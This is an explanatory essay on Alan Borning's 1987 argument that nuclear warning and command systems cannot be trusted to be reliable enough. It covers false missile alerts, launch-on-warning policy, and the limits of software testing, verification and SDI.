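# Alan Borning on Computer Reliability and Nuclear War

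## How Borning came to write about nuclear war, 1971–1986

Alan Borning is a computer scientist who taught at the University of Washington in Seattle from 1980 to 2016. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), he argued that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could responsibly adopt nuclear weapons systems or policies that assume computers will not fail.

The article appeared in February 1987 in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. By then, the United States and the Soviet Union both relied on computers to detect missile attacks and to carry orders to their nuclear forces. Borning argued that these systems had to be more reliable than any other computer system, because a failure could help start a thermonuclear war, and that there was considerable doubt that anyone could make them so. He put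 the burden of proof on those who thought the systems could be reliable enough, rather than trying to prove that they would fail.

### Early career and ThingLab

Borning's *Abbreviated Vita* lists a degree in mathematics from Reed College in 1971 and a doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 1979. Terry Winograd, later a founding member of an organisation of computer scientists worried about nuclear war, supervised the doctorate. Borning moved to the University of Washington in 1980 and, according to Borning's *Biography*, at first worked there mainly on constraint-based programming languages, the subject of the doctoral thesis.

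A constraint, in this sense, is a relation that must always hold between parts of a system. Most programs consist of instructions to carry out in order. In *ThingLab*, the thesis, Borning described a system in which the user states the relations and the computer works out how to keep them true. Temperature conversion is a small example from chapter 6 of *ThingLab*. The user types one rule:

F = 1.8C + 32

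The system constructs two methods from it, one that computes F as 1.8C + 32 and one that computes C as (F − 32)/1.8. If the user enters 100 °C, the system uses the first method to get 1.8 × 100 + 32 = 212 °F. If the user enters 32 °F, it uses the second to get (32 − 32)/1.8 = 0 °C. An ordinary program would need two separate procedures, and a programmer who changed one might forget the other.

Larger simulations join many such rules, so that a change to one value spreads to everything connected with it. According to *ThingLab*, a summary from the University of Texas at Austin, the system can handle this by passing values from one object to the next or by using relaxation, a numerical method that repeatedly adjusts trial values until they fit the rules. The user can also "anchor" a value so that the system must change something else.

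Borning meant ThingLab for people who were not computer experts, and chapter 1 of his thesis, *ThingLab*, presents its features as tools for coping with complexity. The system could maintain a relation, but the user still had to state the right one. Borning came to the subject of nuclear war after years of work on the gap between what people want from a computer and what they manage to tell it. The thesis does not discuss missiles, though, and does not by itself explain the 1987 article.

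### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, the organisation that drew Borning into public argument, began as an electronic discussion group. Computer scientists from Stanford and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) formed the group on PARC's message system in October 1981, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025). One of them, Severo Ornstein, had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computerised air-defence system, and later led the hardware design of the machines that handled messages on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet.

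Accounts of the founding of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) give different years because it happened in steps. According to the author's note in Ornstein's *Computing in the Middle Ages* (2019), Ornstein and his wife, Laura Gould, founded the organisation in 1981. According to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), which traces the founding through the organisation's papers, the members chose the name at a meeting in the summer of 1982 and registered CPSR as a non-profit in early 1983. Finn and DuPont also drew on interviews with seven leading members, including Borning, and on papers that Borning shared.

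PARC was a natural place for such a group to start. Military money dominated American computer science, but researchers knew PARC as a place where they could work without pressure to seek it. PARC's managers neither supported the activism nor threatened the activists. Elsewhere, the organisers of a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth in 1983, and their activism lost some members opportunities in a field that depended on defence contracts.

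The founders modelled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' organisation dating from the 1960s. The doctors had shown how professionals could use their expertise to oppose nuclear war while openly holding a moral position. CPSR also copied their structure of local chapters. Under its own non-profit guidelines, CPSR's main work was education, and it could not lobby for particular bills.

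It was harder to settle what computer scientists should say as professionals, a question Finn and DuPont found in CPSR members' emails from 1982. Lucy Suchman, a PARC researcher who often led the discussions, asked whether CPSR should object to military computing because it was wrong or only because it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, strongly favoured technical arguments, especially those about the limits of computing.

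Programmers can make a technical objection with the authority of experts, but it lapses if engineers find a remedy. A moral objection would survive any improvement in the machines, but programmers have no special standing to make it. In practice CPSR used technical premises to reach moral conclusions. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman did so in 1984, when they attacked a Pentagon programme for military artificial intelligence in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that any such system might act inappropriately in a situation nobody had anticipated, and so nobody should use it for decisions with potentially devastating consequences. In his article, Borning also argues from technical premises to a moral conclusion.

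Borning was a founding member of CPSR and represented the Northwest on its board from 1983 to 1987, while writing and speaking about computers and nuclear war. On 30 November 2016, he and Winograd discussed politics and technical expertise in *My Politics as a Technologist*, a public conversation held by the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington. The Lab said the two would talk about their personal experiences of engaging with policy as technologists and the difficulties they had faced (Tech Policy Lab, 2018). Finn and DuPont cite the conversation to show that Winograd had belonged, before CPSR, to Computer People for Peace, an activist group of the late 1960s and early 1970s, so for him, at least, political activism came before the technical case against nuclear computing.

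### How a missile warning reached commanders

Borning's argument depends on how nuclear forces worked in the 1980s. Both superpowers relied on deterrence, the theory that a country prevents nuclear war by having the weapons, the plans and the visible will to retaliate. In its starkest version, mutual assured destruction, any attack brings massive retaliation that destroys both sides. The threat works only if the attacked country can still retaliate. Either its weapons must survive the first strike, or it must fire them before the strike lands, based on sensor data. The second policy is known as launch on warning.

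The United States had two main kinds of sensors. Satellites could detect the infrared glow of a missile's engine within seconds of launch, but computers took minutes to process the signal into a usable form. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could then detect the missile itself within 15 minutes of launch. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, so commanders who waited for radar to confirm the satellite report had roughly 15 minutes to judge the warning, reach the president and send an order. They had less time if the missile came from a submarine near the coast.

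The data came together at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which had its command post 1,200 feet under the granite of Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers passed their results on to three places:

- Strategic Air Command near Omaha, Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles
- the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon
- Canadian headquarters in Ottawa

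Officers at these posts held a series of telephone conferences to compare what they saw. A Missile Display Conference was fairly routine. If the signs looked worse, the top duty officers held a Threat Assessment Conference. The last stage, a Missile Attack Conference, would bring in the president and the other senior leaders. Borning reported in 1987 that nobody had ever called one.

The Soviet Union had its own satellites, radars and underground command centre, reportedly about 50 kilometres from Moscow.

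### Specifications and proofs

Two terms from software engineering are as important to the argument as the radars. A specification is the written statement of what a system should do in each circumstance. Program verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

The temperature rule illustrates both. Suppose the specification is F = 1.8C + 32, and a program multiplies C by 9, divides by 5 and adds 32. Since 9/5 = 1.8, this proves that the program gives the same answer as the rule for every possible C, leaving aside rounding. Now suppose that the person who wrote the specification typed 23 instead of 32, and the programmer followed it faithfully. The same reasoning still proves the program "correct", but it gives the boiling point of water as 203 °F instead of 212 °F.

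Borning therefore thought "proof of correctness" a misnomer and suggested "proof of relative consistency". The proof compares one formal description with another, and cannot show that either matches what people wanted. A thermometer would soon reveal the misprint, but an omission is harder to find because people may have no reason to notice it until the event they overlooked happens, as when the designers of a radar system forgot about the moon.

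### From seminar to journal

Some of the research for the article began in a graduate seminar, "Computer Reliability and Nuclear War", at the University of Washington in the autumn of 1982, a few months after CPSR chose its name. Borning presented parts of an early version in 1984 at the fourth congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which printed it in its *Report* that October. A version based on that text appeared in the January–February 1985 issue of *Computers and People*, a small Massachusetts magazine. The byline listed CPSR before the university as Borning's affiliation.

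Edmund Berkeley, the magazine's editor, ran an editorial on the same theme. In it he calculated that if each of 10,000 steps has a 99.99 per cent chance of going right, the chance that all of them go right is only about one in three (more exactly, 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or 37 per cent). Borning's article has no such calculation. Berkeley's figure depends on knowing the steps and their odds, and Borning was more worried about events that nobody had anticipated.

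The 1985 article is less than six pages long. By 1987 it had grown to twenty pages, with more than 140 references and new sections on fighting a limited nuclear war and on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile defence. CPSR evidently valued both versions, since Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019) lists them in adjacent folders.

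Borning's tone changed most on launch on warning. In 1985 he called it "simply not an acceptable policy" and "foolhardy". Neither phrase appears in the 1987 text, where he wrote that formal adoption of the policy had always been controversial and that there was doubt whether it was practical, and introduced criticisms of one advocate's proposal with "Some would argue". The readership may explain the change. *Communications of the ACM* went to a profession that received a great deal of Pentagon money, and in 1985 it had published a favourable assessment of the military AI programme that CPSR opposed. Borning still opposed launching on warning in 1987, describing it as "quite dangerous", and he gave the same answer as before on whether either country could responsibly depend on computers that never fail.

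Borning was somewhat more worried about the risk itself in the 1987 revision. In 1985 he saw "room for doubt" that military systems could be reliable enough, and in 1987 he called the doubt "considerable". He also changed his description of a nuclear war from an isolated computer or operator error from "probably not a significant risk" to "probably not a primary risk". In both texts he located the main danger in a combination of an international crisis, alerts that reinforce one another, and computer or human error. In 1987 he added "computer system misdesign" to that combination.

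The most important difference between the 1985 and 1987 articles concerns misdesign. The 1985 list of causes of failure names hardware failures, errors in hardware and software design, and human mistakes. The 1987 list begins with incorrect or incomplete specifications, errors that Borning calls "perhaps the most pernicious". The 1985 article had already asked, in a heading, how anyone knows that a specification describes what they want, and had already used the rising moon as its example, but it raised the question as a weakness of one technique, proof. By 1987 Borning treated the problem as the main long-term obstacle to building any reliable complex system, one that better engineering would not remove because it arises before the engineering starts.

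Both versions end by turning from computing to politics. Borning wrote in 1987 that the threat of nuclear war is a political problem and that people must look for a political solution.

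## False missile alerts and the case against launch on warning

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose to 200, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research group. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, and the screens cleared. Soon the screens showed land-based missiles coming from the Soviet Union, and then a display in the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

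The duty controller ordered about 100 B-52 crews to board their bombers and start the engines, so that the planes could escape before any warheads arrived. Missile crews went to a higher state of alert. In Hawaii, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The top duty officers held a Threat Assessment Conference. They had good reason to doubt the warning, because NORAD itself saw no attack, the command posts were receiving different information, and the displays followed no logical pattern. By Borning's account, the officers cancelled the alert 3 minutes and 12 seconds after it began.

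NORAD left the system as it was, hoping the fault would recur. It did on the afternoon of 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again.

Engineers traced the fault to one chip in a computer that passed NORAD's results to the other command posts. To test the lines, this computer constantly sent messages in the same form as a real attack warning, but with a zero for the number of missiles detected. When the chip failed, the computer began filling that field with random digits. The messages included no check for such errors, which Borning called "a grave oversight". As a simple check, the originating computer could have added a final digit equal to the sum of the others, so that 000 was sent as 0000. If a fault had then changed this to 2000, the final digit would have revealed the error, because 2 + 0 + 0 is not 0.

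Records released since 1987 change parts of this account. The wrong digit was apparently a 2, which turned 000 into 002 or 200. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to President Carter, Defence Secretary Harold Brown listed a third incident, which lasted six seconds on 28 May. He also wrote that the 3 June incident lasted about 30 minutes. Borning's shorter figure may cover only one stage of it. A land-based missile reaches its target in half an hour, so in a real attack the first warheads would have landed before the officers had finished dealing with the alert. Brown also told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

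### The test data of November 1979

Data simulating a Soviet attack, rather than a broken chip, caused an earlier false alert on 9 November 1979. The data reached NORAD's live displays, which showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later National Security Archive collection. Ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

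Borning blamed an operator for connecting the live system to a computer that was running a test tape. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. NORAD was testing software on its own warning computers, and the simulated attack somehow appeared on the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

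### How close the alerts came to war

Borning agreed with most reviewers that the United States was "nowhere near to launching its missiles" during these alerts. The procedures gave people enough time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning. They also required confirmation from a second, independent kind of sensor, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Something that causes a false reading on an infrared satellite is unlikely to cause one on a radar at the same moment. In June 1980 the fault was in the link beyond the sensors, and officers who checked the sensors found their readings correct.

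The verdict still looks right, but the margin of safety was thinner than Borning could have known. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, described in a memoir how a military assistant, William Odom, phoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and woke him at three in the morning. Odom reported first 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to strike back. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* puts it on 3 June 1980. In either case, the second source of data worked as Borning said it should.

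A submarine launch would leave even less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes another false warning, this one of a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that the warning had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

### Tight coupling

Borning worried more about what a similar error might do in a crisis. After one chip failed, crews across the United States had gone to their bombers and an aircraft had taken off in Hawaii. Soviet observers might have noticed and raised the readiness of their own forces, which American sensors would have detected. He therefore treated the two countries' nuclear forces as one tightly coupled system, in which a change in one part quickly forces changes in others and leaves little time to correct errors. The mobilisations before the First World War had interacted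 in this way.

Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness on 3 June. But when a reporter asked an assistant defence secretary about the danger of escalating responses, he replied, "I'm going to duck that question."

Borning's example of how a crisis changes the meaning of a warning came from the political scientist Paul Bracken. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, four reports reached American commanders:

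- Unidentified jets were flying over Turkey. They were a flock of swans.
- A hundred Soviet fighters were over Syria. The aircraft were part of an escort for the Syrian president.
- Someone had shot down a British bomber over Syria. It had come down because of mechanical trouble.
- A Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles. It was on a scheduled exercise.

General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that several unrelated events might together set off NATO's war plan, which at the time meant a single massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. People had seen a pattern in the events because they were expecting one; no computer had failed.

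A warning is much more likely to be real during a crisis, as a hypothetical example (not Borning's) shows. Suppose there is one serious false alert a year, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. Over 1,000 years there would be about 1,000 false warnings and one real one, so about one warning in 1,000 would be real. If a crisis raised the yearly chance of attack to 1 in 10, about one warning in 11 would be real. Officers would be right to take the same display about 90 times more seriously, but if they acted on it, they would still be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

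An estimate of one false alert a year has some support. A White House analyst in the Nixon administration expected about that many from the new warning satellites alone, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

A false display could also coincide with a real launch. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tested 50 to 60 missiles a year, so if the test dates were random, there was a test on about one day in seven. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, described real launches near the Kuril Islands that led to a Threat Assessment Conference because one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

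### What happened on the Soviet side

Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed in similar ways. One had, while he was working on the subject. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five missiles launched from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently registered as the glow of missile engines. The incident became public only after the Cold War.

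Petrov's decision supports Borning's claim that human judgement kept errors from spreading. His reasoning would not always have worked, since in June 1980 the American screens showed hundreds of missiles. Petrov's alert also came at a bad time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, an event Borning cited as evidence of problems in Soviet command and control.

There is also evidence that alerts could interact. Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, report that during a NATO exercise that November, which simulated a nuclear attack, the Soviet Union responded by putting fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany. Borning feared that alerts like this could set off a chain of further alerts, but in this case the chain went no further.

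### Why planners wanted to launch on warning

In all these incidents people had time to discover the mistake. Launch on warning would take most of that time away. Its supporters justified it by pointing to the growing accuracy of missiles. Older Soviet missiles typically landed within about 1,400 metres of their targets, and newer ones within about 350 metres, close enough to threaten even a hardened underground silo. The United States might lose much of its land-based force if it waited for the explosions. If it launched its missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived, the warheads would hit empty silos, and a Soviet planner who expected this would have less reason to attack.

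The Congressional Research Service (1981) discussed launch on warning as one of nine ways to deal with the vulnerability of missiles in silos. It cost almost nothing extra, while others were far more expensive. The Pentagon wanted to shuttle 200 new MX missiles among 5,000 shelters in Nevada and Utah, but both states refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*. The government eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos, where they were as vulnerable as the missiles they replaced.

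The Soviet Union had more reason to worry, since it kept a higher proportion of its warheads on land. NATO's Pershing II missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less.

Officials often preferred the phrase "launch under attack", but the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it the same way as launch on warning. Borning had to work out from testimony and other published sources whether the United States already had such an option. Declassified records at the National Security Archive show that planners had put it into the nuclear war plan by 1 October 1979. Odom objected within the White House that the warning systems were "just not good enough", and that the American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. A few weeks later, NORAD's screens showed the simulated attack.

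Pentagon analysts also had doubts about launch on warning. In 1978 they wrote that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but should not have to. A 1981 study considered an attack that began with submarine missiles aimed at the command system. Leaders would have 3.5 minutes to assess the warning, decide and send the order, and the analysts found no combination of equipment and procedures that was fast enough. This finding supports Borning's doubt that the policy was practical.

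### Garwin's calculation

Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant, proposed a more careful version of launch on warning. The United States would switch the system on only if its missile submarines became vulnerable. If several infrared satellites detected a massive attack, it would launch about 50 missiles, which might be launched unarmed and then armed in flight by a coded radio command. The response would be worked out in advance, so national leaders would only have to judge whether a massive attack was really under way.

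Garwin argued that stray signals would almost never set off such a system. A 20-digit code has 10²⁰ possible values. If random signals arrived 1,000 times a minute, far more often than he expected, the number of guesses in a year would be:

1,000 × 60 × 24 × 365 = 525,600,000

Dividing by 10²⁰ gives a chance of about 5 in a trillion a year that one of them is right. Garwin estimated that such accidents would shorten the average life by less than 0.1 seconds. As a rough check, if a person has 35 years left to live and an accidental launch would kill them, on average halfway through those years, the expected loss is 5 in a trillion × 35 × 17.5 years, or about a tenth of a second. Garwin's design required two codes, which would reduce the risk further.

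Borning accepted the calculation as "correct in a narrow sense" but thought it highly misleading, because it covers only one path to disaster. Garwin's system would rely on infrared satellites alone and so give up dual phenomenology. Sending the missiles unarmed would not help much, since Soviet commanders would see 50 missiles coming and might fire back. If there were, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that leaders mistook a false warning for a real one, that risk would be about 20 million times greater than the risk from stray signals, and adding digits to the code would not reduce it.

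On 10 January 1984, a fault in the guidance computer of an armed Minuteman missile produced a message that the missile was preparing to launch itself. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid, according to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. The officer in charge later denied there had been any real risk of a launch.

Garwin's case was better than Borning's criticism suggests. His calculation addressed the specific worry that missiles might be launched without authority, and it is convincing on that point. He also took false warnings into account. He proposed unarmed missiles partly because sensors might be wrong, and limited their number so that a mistake would not use up the whole force. He could also argue that if the threat of a quick launch prevents enough deliberate attacks, it might make nuclear war less likely overall, even though it adds some risk of an accident.

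That depends on how much the threat adds to deterrence. With submarines safe at sea, an attacker already faces devastating retaliation, as Garwin concedes in his own condition for switching on the system. Launching quickly would not save many lives by destroying Soviet missiles on the ground, either. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987), Garwin said that after a first strike the Soviet Union would be ready to fire its remaining missiles as soon as it saw American ones coming. Borning's argument is therefore stronger while the submarines are safe, but the choice would be much harder if they became vulnerable.

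### Blair's alternative and Johnson's lawsuits

Some officials hoped to gain the deterrent effect of launch on warning without committing to it. General Ellis of Strategic Air Command testified that the option was useful because an enemy could never be certain that the United States would not use it. A directive signed by President Reagan similarly stated that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do.

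Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, thought such statements were a poor guide to what would happen. In September 1985 he told a House subcommittee that the forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning", because the military had little confidence that it could absorb an attack and then retaliate. He considered the warning system fairly tolerant of faults, but not tolerant enough to justify this reliance.

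Blair's long-term alternative, "no immediate second use", was for the United States to wait 24 hours after a Soviet attack before authorising any offensive operation. If a warning was false, leaders would find out when no warheads arrived. Submarines could keep the weapons safe, but leaders would also need a way to send orders a day after a nuclear attack, and many experts doubted that the communications of the 1980s would survive that long. Blair's policy therefore required very durable communications instead of the near-perfect warning computers needed for launch on warning. A communications failure would weaken retaliation under Blair's policy, but it would not start a war by mistake.

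Borning saw the pressure to launch early as a symptom of deeper problems. One was the doctrine that a nuclear force must include missiles and command posts at known, fixed locations.

Clifford Johnson, whom Borning thanked for help with the article, challenged launch on warning in court. He argued that launching on an electronic warning in peacetime would take away Congress's power to declare war and hand the president's power of decision to a computer. A district court dismissed the case in 1984. At the appeal hearing in July 1985, recorded in the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985), the government's lawyer said the issue was whether a court should decide the matter at all, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision". He argued that the Constitution left such military questions to Congress and the president.

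The judges challenged both sides. One asked whether building a system that could strike without a human decision amounted to a declaration of war. They also pressed Johnson's lawyer on whether the capability already existed, and she gave inconsistent answers. In a second suit, still before the district court when Borning wrote, Johnson alleged that the defence secretary was already operating such a system. Neither suit ended the policy.

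### Policy in 2026

The United States still keeps the option of launching on warning. The Arms Control Association describes launch under attack as an "interim" posture that remains in effect for all silo-based missiles. George W. Bush criticised high alert as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture in office. Lewis (2007) noted in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* that the official US position is not to rely on launch on warning, which does not rule out using it.

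The time limits have hardly changed either. Military personnel have three or four minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016). The president then has less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch, von Hippel (2024) estimates in *The Author Responds*, and would be under pressure from Strategic Command if it believed the attack was real.

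The Trump administration decided against a formal nuclear posture review in 2026. Its new nuclear strategy, which the Arms Control Association (2026) described in August, puts more weight on limited nuclear options in regional crises. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* reports that the administration promised in May to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions.

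Russia has been more open about launching on warning. Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggested that this was its policy. Russian nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. China may also be moving toward launch on warning. IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* reports that China is developing faster warning and command systems, which outside analysts say could support launch on warning for its silo-based missiles.

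Hayes (2026) summarizes US Strategic Command's instructions for handling missile warnings and errors, and suggests that nuclear-armed states should at least share such procedures with one another.

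## Why testing and proof could not make the software trustworthy

Launch on warning would be much less dangerous if commanders could trust the computers it depends on. To make computers more reliable, engineers in the 1980s duplicated components, tested programs, and were starting to prove mathematically that programs were correct. Borning accepted that these methods worked, and thought NORAD, whose main computers were a 1960s design, should use them more. But he argued that they could not give anyone enough confidence in a system whose real test would be a nuclear crisis.

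### Backups that fail together

Some component of a large system will always be faulty, so engineers install backups. Suppose that two backups each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 uses, or one in a million. Now suppose that a single event, such as a fire, can knock out both at once, and that the chance of this is 1 in 10,000. The total risk is about:

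1/1,000,000 + 1/10,000 = 101/1,000,000

The total of 101 in a million is roughly 100 times the original estimate. Making each backup ten times more reliable would only reduce it to about 100 in a million.

In 1975 a fire in one tray of electrical cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled many of the plant's redundant safety systems. Borning took it as a reason to distrust very low failure estimates that assume that systems fail independently.

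Backups also make a system more complicated. The space shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different system, and all five had to stay synchronised, which a single computer would not need to do. In 1981 a synchronisation failure delayed the first shuttle launch at the last minute. A patch for an earlier timing error had created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would be out of step when switched on.

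The designers of the Arpanet had tried to ensure that no single hardware fault could bring down the whole network. In October 1980, after several years of operation, an unusual hardware fault brought it down by causing a high-priority process to run out of control and use up the resources that other processes needed.

### What testing can show

Engineers can test a bridge with a few loads because a small change in the load produces a small change in the strain. A bridge that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 15. But changing one digit of a program's input can send the program down a completely different path, as Parnas (1985) explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Nor can anyone try every input. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need nearly 600 years.

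Testers therefore choose a sample. Borning noted that it takes prohibitively long to show in this way that errors are rare. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

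n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The shuttle's fault had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing at each start-up, so testers would have needed about 200 start-ups without a failure to rule out a fault that frequent. Fifty start-ups had a 47 per cent chance of missing it. To show that a warning system fails in fewer than one crisis in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 crises without a failure. Even ruling out a failure rate of one in ten would take about 30 crises, and Borning thought it unacceptably dangerous to have many periods of high alert just to test the system.

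The trials must also all be run on the same version of the program. Borning cited an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of software fixes introduce a new error, so a system that passed its tests may have new faults after it is fixed. An arms race makes this worse, because each new weapon on either side requires more changes to the software.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 NORAD's warning system indicated, with 99.9 per cent certainty, that the Soviet Union had launched a massive missile attack. A radar at Thule in Greenland had picked up echoes from the rising moon. The Canadian air marshal in command ordered a check, which took 15 to 20 minutes according to Thompson's *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*. That was at least half the flight time of a Soviet missile.

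The officers had reasons to doubt the warning. The radar system was new, relations were fairly calm and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, adds that an attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

No component had broken, and the program may have done exactly what its designers intended, but they had not thought about the moon. The 99.9 per cent can only have measured how well the echoes fitted the designers' description of an attack.

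Brian Cantwell Smith of CPSR used the incident to argue that a proof would not have helped. Programmers build a simplified model of the world and write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof compares the program with the specification, not with the world, and Smith wrote that there was no theory of how a model relates to the world. He used the term "relative consistency" before Borning recommended it in 1987.

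Smith's simplest example is a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14, and gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. That answer satisfies the specification, so the programmer adds a rule that neither factor may be 1. The program could still return −1 and −14. These useless answers are easy to spot, and the specification can be corrected again. The designers at Thule could also correct their omission, because the moon rises every day and soon exposed it. But an omission that matters only when two countries are on high alert could stay hidden until a crisis.

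Simulation has the same weakness. Designers who forget the moon when they write the warning program will probably leave it out of the simulator too. Thompson, a critic of automated launch decisions, made the same point and concluded that reliable automatic launch on warning was impossible, "not ever". That is too strong if the system is being compared with people. Smith admitted that human reasoning also depends on partial models, and that a person given a few seconds to decide whether to destroy Europe should worry us as much as a computer would. He proposed negotiating treaties to slow the weapons down. The officers in 1960 had time to consider facts from outside the model, such as Khrushchev's whereabouts.

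### The dispute over Fetzer

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, which *Communications of the ACM* published in September 1988. He argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how it will behave. He concluded that program verification in the full sense was impossible.

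Ten researchers replied in a furious letter that called Fetzer's article ill-informed and criticised the editors for printing it. They thought he was attacking a claim that people in the field did not make, since those people knew that a proof about a program could not guarantee how a chip would behave. Verification can also cover the compiler that translates the program and the design of the chip, but it cannot cover the physical chip.

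Fetzer was right about the logic, but the gap he described between program and machine is probably easier to manage than the one Smith described between the specification and the world. Parnas pointed out that hardware consists largely of many copies of small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively. They have no similar way to test whether a specification has left something out, so Smith's gap is the more serious problem for a warning system.

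### Software for a missile shield

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) combined all these difficulties. In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". A Pentagon study estimated that the software would need 6 to 10 million lines of code.

The best time to destroy a missile is while its engine is burning, because the missile is then bright, fragile and still carrying all its warheads. The system would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, so national leaders would have almost no chance to take part in the decision. Later the missile might release about ten warheads, along with decoys, which would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to stop them, as they re-entered the atmosphere, might last only 40 seconds.

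The Pentagon could not easily dismiss criticism from David Parnas, a prominent software engineer. He had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not object to defence research in general. In May 1985 SDI's managers invited him to join an advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day, as Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI*. He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

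Parnas argued that programmers would have to write the software without knowing what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like, or which of their own computers would survive the start of the battle. They could not test it under realistic conditions. Military software normally becomes reliable because people fix it in use. The Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam soldiers worked in computer trucks with debugging notes on the walls. A missile attack would be over before anyone could repair the software.

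David Parnas did not expect proof to help. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and SDI had no trustworthy specification against which to prove a program correct. He wrote that he was "not a modest man" but could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and he did not expect another 20 years of research to change that.

John McCarthy, who helped found artificial intelligence, disagreed. Smith had listed one of his 1963 papers among the foundations of program verification. In *Computing for SDI*, McCarthy (1985) wrote that no law of computer science prevented people from verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter that July, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of going beyond their competence to support a political cause. He was right that no such law exists, but Parnas's complaint about the missing specification would stand even if programmers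 could prove anything about their programs.

### The Eastport group's answer

After Parnas left the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, the remaining members concluded in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that the software was feasible if the Pentagon changed the design. Contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory costing less than 5 per cent of the total. They had also assumed that all parts of the system would coordinate closely. The group found that in some cases tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent, while making the system much harder to test. It preferred small groups of satellites that could act mostly on their own.

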